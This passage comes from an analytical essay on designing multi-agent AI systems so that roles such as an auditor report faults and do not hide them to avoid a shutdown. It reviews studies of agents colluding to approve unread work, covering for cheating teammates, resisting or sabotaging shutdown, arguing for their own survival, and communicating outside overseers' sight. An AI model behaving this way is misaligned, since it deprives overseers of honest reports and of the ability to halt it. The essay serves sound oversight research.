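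*PROVE* provides some evidence that training can work without distant rewards. Each agent writes a private note after every round, and training credits that note only for the agent's next verdict. The improvement still lasted for four rounds beyond the longest training games.

No experiment has measured how the length of the scoring period affects the number of reports. Zarov and colleagues warn that long-term objectives may encourage groups of agents to seek survival, but they present this as a concern, not a finding. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in Malenfant's game suggests that at least some models would respond to a shorter period as the arithmetic predicts, if they knew how the engineers scored them.

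### Replacing every role when one fails

An auditor that reports the executor's false records is itself replaced if the engineers respond by replacing all four roles. If they replace only the executor, the auditor gains 2 points by reporting and loses nothing.

Replacing one role may not end the collusion, however. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a version of the same game as *PROVE* and waited until pairs of agents had started approving work without reading the logs. Cahyono then replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy and stopped the reward. The fresh copies never approved unread work, but the agents that stayed still did so in 56 to 99 percent of their verdicts, depending on the model.

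When the reward continued, the new agents often learned to collude too. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs when Cahyono replaced one agent, compared with 2 of 15 when Cahyono replaced both. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash colluded again in every run, whichever agents Cahyono had replaced.

The engineers therefore have good reason to replace every role that took part in a cover-up. They can do this without discouraging honest reports if they replace only the role at fault when another role reports it, but replace all the roles involved when they discover a fault that several had hidden. Competition authorities use a similar approach when they spare the first member of a cartel to confess. It is difficult, however, to tell whether a role hid a fault or missed it.

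No experiment has compared these rules in AI systems. The best evidence that a shared fate discourages reporting still comes from the behaviour of members of Congress whose seats depend on their party's president.

### The same weights in every role

When one model fills all four roles, one role's stake in keeping the system running can spread to the others, although sharing a model doesn't create that stake. For example, if the developer responds to false records by retraining the model, the auditor's weights change along with the executor's. Copies of the same model are also more likely to stay silent together.

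A company can instead give different roles to different models, but it then has to test and maintain several models, and can use the best one in only some of the roles.

Mixing different models may only modestly improve how well they catch each other's errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models work out what their teammates know in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Four different Claude models misread a teammate together in 7.5 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for copies of Claude Opus, even though the models in the mixed group were less accurate individually. Most shared errors occurred because some cases were hard for every model, which alone made joint errors about 4 to 11 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. The mixed group came entirely from Anthropic, and models from different developers might differ more.

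Agents built on different models can also learn to collude. When Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh one running another developer's model and left the reward in place, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs.

Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, proposes hiding which model fills each role. Dietrich is developing a system in which three AI advocates assess a political statement and a supervisor combines their scores. The supervisor currently sees the name of each advocate's model, so it might favour an advocate that runs on the same model as itself. Dietrich would remove the names from everything the supervisor, the advocates and the fact-checker pass to each other, but keep them in a log for people to inspect.

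This takes almost no effort, but Dietrich has not tested it in the system. It may also leave the more important trigger in place, since models in the peer-preservation experiments responded to a record of good cooperation, which can remain without any names.

Dietrich also argues that a system's design matters more than the choice of models. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, at least for honesty about a teammate's cheating. When agents worked in teams with a cheating member, Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87 to 97 percent of their final reports, and the other models did so in at most 20 percent.

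### Lasting memory

Memory lets a role build up things that a halt would destroy, such as a good reputation or a partner's trust. The evidence for this effect is weak, but there is much better evidence that memory keeps collusion going after the original reason for it has disappeared.

After Cahyono told colluding pairs of agents that rewards had stopped, they still approved each other's unread work in 56 to 100 percent of rounds, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memories ended this in every pair. Removing only one part of the memory (the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts) usually didn't. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the chat, while DeepSeek continued whichever part it lost. The agents had no reward left to protect and nobody had threatened to shut them down, so they were colluding out of a habit that their memories preserved.

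Stored notes can also become a channel between roles. OpenAI found that the unauthorised communication among its agents often began when one agent saved a note for its own later use. Other agents came across the note and realised they could exchange messages in the same place.

Wiping the auditor's memory before every task would also remove the records it needs. The engineers could instead give a fresh auditor the old sensor readings and inspection records, but not its predecessor's conversations or verdicts, which Cahyono found could sustain collusion. The new auditor would still have most of the useful information.

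Training may also reduce collusion. Agents trained with *PROVE* kept their full memories, including the feedback that had led earlier agents to collude. They still sometimes wrote notes in favour of relaxing the rule, but they acted on those notes in their next verdict 9 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent before training.

### Open-ended goals and budgets that carry over

A role with an open-ended goal, such as finding as many discrepancies as possible, always has more to gain from staying on. Letting a role save resources has a similar effect. Suppose the engineers score the auditor one task at a time but let it keep unused computing time, and it has saved enough to earn 3 extra points later. Its stake rises from 0.5 to 3.5 points. This cancels the benefit of the short scoring period, because the auditor's expected loss from a halt is now 2.8 points, more than the 2 it earns by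 reporting.

The opposite design gives the system a task with a clear end and a budget that expires. Expiring budgets encourage waste, because a role may spend whatever it has left on unnecessary checks. They also leave some hard problems unsolved.

The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence for this feature, since many of the agents that risked their runs for the group had little time left. OpenAI also reports that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible for the incident, and that they rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. But an agent that runs for longer has more chances to find a message board and misbehave, whether or not it values its remaining budget.

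OpenAI has since expanded its use of training rewards for agents that identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. Because an agent can succeed by stopping, it should have less reason to continue a hopeless task, though OpenAI has not yet published a test of how these rewards affect the way agents report on each other.

### Reports that trigger a halt

The auditor's stake discourages reporting only because a report is likely to lead to a halt. With a stake of 10 and a reward of 2, the auditor reports if fewer than one in five reports end in a halt. The engineers could aim for this by correcting most false records and halting the system only for faults that put people in danger. A committee between the report and the halt wouldn't help if it nearly always decided to halt the system.

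Breaking the link altogether would be dangerous because some faults need a fast response. After the July incident, OpenAI told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a quick halt could have prevented a great deal of harm.

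Claude Opus 4.8 almost stopped giving false labels when researchers reversed what the developer would do with the labels. This is the best evidence that consequences affect honesty, but the consequence was retraining, not a halt of the judge's own system.

### Reviewing a design

Engineers can look for a shared survival interest before they switch a system on, and then test whether it affects the roles' behaviour:

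1. List what each role would lose in a halt, including future points, unspent budget, memory and changes to its weights. Do this separately for closing, replacing and retraining the system.
2. Look for a role that would lose nothing.
3. Check that this role can see the faults that matter and can reach the overseer without going through another role.
4. Plant faults whose discovery would cause a halt and similar faults whose discovery would not, and compare how many the role reports.

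The water company's original design fails at the second step because all four roles expect to lose 10 points. If the engineers start rewarding the auditor for each task separately, the design passes or nearly passes. They then need to check that the auditor gets its sensor data directly, not through records the executor can edit. They should also make sure the roles can follow the rules. In Cahyono's game, collusion began because the agents had to read logs that were too long to send.

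For the planted faults, the engineers could announce that false records from the northern pumping stations will lead to a halt, while those from the southern stations will lead only to a correction. They would swap the regions halfway through, in case faults are easier to spot in one of them. About 60 faults of each kind would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in reporting from 90 to 70 percent. They would have to carry out some of the halts, since roles that remember an empty threat may stop believing it.

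| Reports when a correction would follow | Reports when a halt would follow | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | The auditor reports honestly, or it recognises the test |
| Many | Few | The auditor hides faults to avoid a halt |
| Few | Few | The auditor misses the faults, protects the executor in any case, or has a habit of approving |

When reports are rare in both conditions, the engineers can give the same records to a copy of the auditor with an empty memory. If the copy reports the faults, something in the original auditor's memory probably kept it from reporting them. If the copy doesn't report them either, the engineers can try a different model, which may not miss the same faults.

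They should change as little else as possible. Cahyono also planted faulty work among colluding pairs, but only after telling them that complete logs would now fit in their messages. The agents approved just 2 of 135 faulty pieces. This is encouraging evidence that removing the cause of collusion can end it, but an engineer who didn't know what the agents had been approving before the change would have thought them just as reliable.

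Dietrich suggests running identical inputs with and without signs of monitoring to find out whether a role behaves well only when people are watching. In one such comparison, from *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, 31 percent of agents that expected an auditor reported the cheating teammate, compared with 29 percent of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The engineers should still test their own models, because the models in that study differed so much from one another.

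The table ranks the seven features by how strongly they create a stake, and then by the strength of the evidence from AI systems.

| Design feature | Strength of the mechanism | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A role's own report triggers the halt | Strong: it turns an honest report into a loss | Moderate: reversing the consequence of a label greatly changed one model's honesty |
| Reward over many future tasks | Strong: every future task adds to the stake | Weak to moderate: some models follow payoffs closely, but nobody has varied the scoring period |
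| Replacing every role when one fails | Strong: the auditor pays for the executor's fault | Weak: no direct test on AI systems |
| Reward for the whole system's output | Moderate: it dilutes the reward for reporting | Weak to moderate: outside reports fell in two of three situations, with no comparison model |
| Open-ended goals and budgets that carry over | Moderate: there is always something left to lose | Weak: a few cases from one incident |
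| Lasting memory | Weak as a source of a stake, strong in preserving collusion | Strong for preserving collusion, thin for creating a stake |
| The same weights in every role | Weak alone: it spreads a stake that already exists | Moderate for shared errors and easier coordination, thin for creating a stake |

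## Can AI roles check one another without a stake of their own?

A role needs a reason to look for faults, but that reason doesn't have to depend on the system staying in service. Designers can reward a role for finding faults and make sure it loses nothing by reporting them. How they should do this depends on what the role could lose, which might be future points, its weights or the chance to finish a task.

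The difficulty comes from Madison's mechanism, since an official who values an office enough to defend it also has a reason to avoid losing it. The water company's auditor opens the valve records because it earns points for finding discrepancies, and it hides the false inspections so that it can keep earning them. If the engineers stopped scoring it, it would lose nothing in a halt, but it would also gain nothing by reporting. Any small drawback to looking, such as the computing time it takes, would then tip it towards leaving the records closed. Training might have given it a habit of checking them anyway, but the company separated the roles so that it wouldn't have to rely on good habits.

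### Paying an outside auditor for each finding

Suppose the engineers hire another company's AI system to audit the records, and it has no other job at the water company. It earns 2 points for each report the engineers confirm and loses 1 point for each unfounded one. If a suspicious record has a chance *p* of being false, reporting it earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, or 3p − 1. The auditor therefore expects to gain points by reporting any record that it thinks has more than a one-in-three chance of being false.

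If the auditor finds 100 suspicious records, each with a 40 percent chance of being false, it reports them all and earns about 20 points (80 for the 40 real faults, minus 60 for the 60 false alarms). The engineers have to investigate all 60 false alarms. If every report stopped the pumps, they would soon be tempted to ignore the auditor. If the chance were 30 percent, the auditor would report nothing, and about 30 faults would go unreported.

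The engineers can move this threshold, because it equals the charge divided by the sum of the charge and the reward.

| Reward for a confirmed report | Charge for an unfounded report | The auditor reports if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |

The best ratio depends on the damage each mistake does. If an unfounded report wastes one day and a missed fault wastes nine, the engineers should want to hear about any fault that is more than 10 percent likely to be real, so the last row would suit them.

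They must also be able to confirm true reports. If they confirm only half of them, the auditor incurs the charge for the other half, and the threshold in the original example rises from one in three to two in three. An executor that hides the evidence well would therefore also make the auditor report less often.

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't by itself remove the stake. Suppose the auditor expects to make five more findings at this company, worth 10 points in total, and would lose the contract in a halt. Like the critic in the earlier calculation, it gains 2 points by reporting and expects to lose 8. To remove the stake, the engineers would have to guarantee it the same amount of work after a halt, perhaps on the replacement system.

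The best evidence for cutting this dependence comes from human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a common fund, and checked their work with repeat measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut emissions. But the experiment didn't pay auditors for each violation they found, so it is better evidence for guaranteed work than for payment per finding.

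The main objection to paying an auditor per finding is that the auditor then profits from faults. It has no reason to suggest changes that would prevent them, and its income falls as the executor improves. Still, a single outside auditor with no stake can be worth having even if it misses many faults, because it can make hiding a known fault a worse choice for the other roles.

### Replacing the roles at different times

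About a third of United States Senate seats are up for election every two years, so no single election can remove every senator. The water company could also stagger the replacement of its AI roles, though the benefit there would be that a role about to leave has little left to lose.

Suppose each of the four roles serves for 20 tasks and is then replaced by a fresh model. With the earlier numbers, a role would rather report a fault once fewer than five tasks remain. If all four roles start together, they would rather report during only the last four of every 20 tasks. If they start five tasks apart, one of them always has between one and five tasks left, and it would rather report during four of every five tasks. Staggering the starts therefore raises the share of the time when some role is willing to report from 20 to 80 percent, without changing any role's score.

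However, the departing role has to know about the fault. If the proposer is leaving but never sees inspection records, its willingness to report is useless. The engineers could instead use several auditors with overlapping terms. Two auditors starting ten tasks apart would cover 40 percent of the time, and four starting five tasks apart would cover 80 percent.

The terms also have to be final. A senator can run again, so the approach of an election doesn't reduce their stake. The Comptroller General, who runs the audit office of Congress, can serve only one 15-year term. An AI role whose behaviour protects its weights is more like the senator, because the same model may return in the next term.

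Nobody appears to have tested staggered terms for AI roles facing a halt. Cahyono's replacement experiments suggest a serious drawback, because staggering always leaves old roles in place that can teach the newcomer to collude. The engineers could reduce this risk by hiding the old roles' messages from the new one, but a newcomer that works with the others every day may still pick up their habits.

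### Keeping the weights of a retired model

Developers can also reduce what a model loses in a halt by preserving its weights, as Anthropic promised in November 2025. Anthropic reports that in the tests that partly prompted this promise, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival, especially when its successor wouldn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option.

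Archiving a model's weights doesn't address that complaint well, because stored weights do nothing to promote the model's values while a successor with different values is in use. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences about future models. This comes closer to addressing the complaint, but Anthropic doesn't promise to act on those preferences. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had grown attached to it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds that the company hopes to make past models public again at some point. That would make the promise to preserve weights more meaningful for a model whose goals require it to be running.

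Preserving a model's weights removes its stake only if the weights were what it was protecting. Much of the evidence suggests it was protecting its task instead. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work, then asked seven models to respond. The models could check a signature to see whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

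Many of these responses gave no reason, and others called the request suspicious. But between 12 and 26 percent said the task came first, and some others said it was nearly finished. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and still postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In all three sets of tasks, models resisted least when they were told that the task itself had been cancelled. This would be expected if their stake was in finishing the task, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

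*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that in Palisade's tests with unfinished tasks, some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The philosopher David Thorstad gives this result less weight in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), citing a follow-up in which Google DeepMind researchers told three models exactly how to comply and found that the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased resistance if the models were protecting their weights.

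In the Gemini budget test described earlier, by contrast, removing a sentence about wiping the weights nearly ended the sabotage. So preservation may help in some situations and make no difference in others. When the stake is an unfinished task, the engineers could save the auditor's work, pass it to a successor, and tell the auditor so. This takes little effort, but it would fail with a model whose goal is to be the one that finishes the audit. Neither an archive nor a handover would replace the 10 points the auditor expects to earn this year.

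### Training a model to be indifferent to shutdown

Designers can try to make a model indifferent to a loss instead of protecting what it might lose. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, begins with a guard who is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. If it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to do this.

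Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the idea into a formula. The agent has one measure of success for normal operation, *N*, and another for shutting down properly, *H*. If people press the shutdown button after the agent takes action *a*, it receives *H* plus a correction:

correction(a) = expected N if nobody presses the button − expected H if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. At the water company, the auditor expects 10 more points if the system runs and none if it halts, so the engineers would credit the auditor with 10 points whenever they halted the system. Reporting the false inspections would then be worth 2 points instead of −6.

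The credit has to match the points the auditor still expects to earn. Halfway through the year, the auditor expects only 5 more points, so a fixed credit of 10 would give it a reason to provoke a halt, for instance with a false report. A credit that is too small would leave it with part of its original stake in avoiding a halt.

Soares and colleagues show that even a perfectly adjusted correction has two flaws. First, the agent won't give up anything, however small, to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Second, an auditor that wrote a program to scan records overnight would have no reason to make sure the program stopped when the rest of the system did.

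The second flaw is that the agent can raise its expected score by arranging its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose the year's records are equally likely to turn out full of discrepancies, which is worth 20 points to the auditor, or clean, which is worth nothing. If the auditor waits, it expects 10 points. If it instead raises a false alarm to trigger a halt whenever the records are clean, every year without a halt is worth 20 points, so the correction also gives it 20 points after a halt. Its expected score doubles to 20 points.

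Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. They argue that the risk of such an AI manipulating people into shutting it down isn't so serious. It seems serious for an auditor, however, because a convincing false report would be a way to get itself shut down.

### Comparing only lives of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) instead suggests training an agent to have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length, where a life runs until people shut the agent down. The agent chooses at random between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either is. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent is *neutral*, meaning it won't give up anything to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

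The table applies this to the auditor, assuming that some chance of a halt exists whatever it does.

| The auditor's choice | Its points if a halt follows | Its points if the system runs all year |
|---|---|---|
| Report the false inspections | 2 | 12 |
| Hide them | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary auditor weighs each column by its probability. Reporting is worth 4 points on average because it makes a halt 80 percent likely, while hiding is worth nearly 10. A neutral auditor ignores these probabilities and compares the choices within each column. Reporting scores 2 points more than hiding in both columns, so the neutral auditor reports. In theory, this avoids the dilemma, because the auditor still has a reason to score points but no reason to prolong its service.

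The same indifference would be dangerous in the executor. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly and will then probably earn another $100, or it can steal $2 and will probably be stopped. A neutral agent steals, because $2 is more than $1 if people stop it early and $102 is more than $101 if they don't. A neutral executor would similarly fake inspections to save time, however likely that was to cause a halt. Thornley replies that the damage is limited because people can still shut the agent down, but that helps little if nobody has noticed the faked inspections. The engineers would do better to train only the auditor this way.

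Thorstad objects that neutrality also makes agents perform worse. In one small example, an agent can collect a second coin by pressing a button that lengthens its life, but a neutral agent presses the button only half the time. This is true however valuable the second coin is, so the loss can grow without limit. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now for $3 later, but won't try to improve their chances of being around later. This restriction should matter less for an auditor that judges one night's records at a time than for an agent running a long project.

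Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried the method on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* to language models and to neural networks that collect coins in small mazes. The training gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. In unfamiliar mazes, the neutral agents scored 11 to 18 percent higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones. That doesn't answer Thorstad, because the measure compares what each agent collected only with what it could have collected in the length of life it chose.

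The language model results are more directly relevant to collusion. An updated account on the forum LessWrong, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes tests in which two small models could give up points to increase the chance that shutdown came later. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. In an earlier experiment with an even smaller model, where delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, the rate fell from 91 to 47 percent.

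These reductions are large, but a role that still tries to influence its overseer in nearly half of cases should not be in charge of safety records. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, and none had to report on another agent. Llama sometimes avoided influencing its shutdown even when influencing it would have raised its score for every length of life, which suggests that it had learned something cruder than neutrality.

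Another risk is that the executor could switch off an auditor that accepts shutdown too readily. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop orders in files that agents had to read. When the agents couldn't check who had sent the orders, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Claude Fable 5 obeyed one. But in one set of tasks, Fable also ignored 23 percent of genuine stop orders when it had no signature to check, and none when it had one. The engineers should therefore sign their stop orders and train the auditor to check the signature.

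Even a perfect record on such tests would not settle whether AI roles can check one another without a stake of their own. The tests measure what a model does after someone asks it to stop, but if an auditor hides a fault, no one will know there is a reason to ask.

### Judges and inspectors general

Madison made an exception to his rule about appointments for judges. He thought other branches could choose them because permanent tenure would soon end any sense of dependence on whoever had made the appointment. A federal judge may value the office as much as any senator does, but won't lose it over an unpopular ruling.

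Tenure gives judges little reason to look for wrongdoing, though, and courts mostly wait for someone with a grievance to bring a case. The water company could copy this division by having an outside auditor, paid per finding, make the accusation, while a role with guaranteed service decides whether the evidence supports it.

Inspectors general work inside federal departments, where they actively look for waste and fraud, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the department. They don't depend on the department's success, but the president can remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. American Oversight, which campaigns for open government, says in *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* that the administration illegally fired more than a dozen of them within a week of Donald Trump's second inauguration. A federal judge agreed in September 2025 that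 the firings were illegal but didn't reinstate the inspectors, noting that the president could give the required notice and remove them again.

The heads of independent agencies have also lost protection. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire them without cause (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The law is less settled for lower-ranking officials. An October ruling rejected the administration's claim that civil service law usurps presidential power (Wagner 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December, another court let a dismissed immigration judge's case proceed (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and lack the life tenure of other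 federal judges.

Dependence on someone above them weakened these offices, not a stake in the departments they inspected. The water company's auditor could have the same problem even if it had nothing to lose from a shutdown. Managers who dislike expensive shutdowns might replace an auditor that reports too often, and the next one might learn from its predecessor's record that it is safer not to report.

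The engineers could forbid anyone to replace an auditor because of its report until someone outside the chain of command has checked that report. They could still stop the auditor immediately in an emergency, as long as they guaranteed it the same work afterwards if the report proved sound. Permanent tenure would be a poor solution, because the engineers must be able to remove a faulty auditor.

### Which remedy fits which stake?

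The engineers first need to know what the role would lose, since a remedy for one kind of stake may do nothing for another.

| What a halt would cost the role | Most suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Points from future tasks | An outside auditor with guaranteed work after a halt | It profits from faults and may raise false alarms |
| The rest of a fixed term | Final terms that end at different times | Roles that stay may teach newcomers to collude |
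| Its weights | A promise to preserve them | The model has to know about the promise and believe it |
| An unfinished task | Saving the work and handing it to a successor | It fails if the model's goal is to finish the task itself |
| Something the designers can't identify | Training for neutrality | The evidence comes from small models and artificial choices |

Neutrality applies most widely because designers don't need to know what the model values, as long as the model doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake. It is also the hardest to verify, because a model that has only learned to give neutral answers in tests looks the same as a neutral one until an honest report would take it out of service.

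The outside auditor is the better place to start because the engineers can count its false alarms, plant faults to measure what it misses, and change its payments without retraining anything. The auditor should come from a different developer and see no record of how well the company's AI roles have worked together, because models in the peer-preservation experiments protected other models even when they had nothing to lose themselves.
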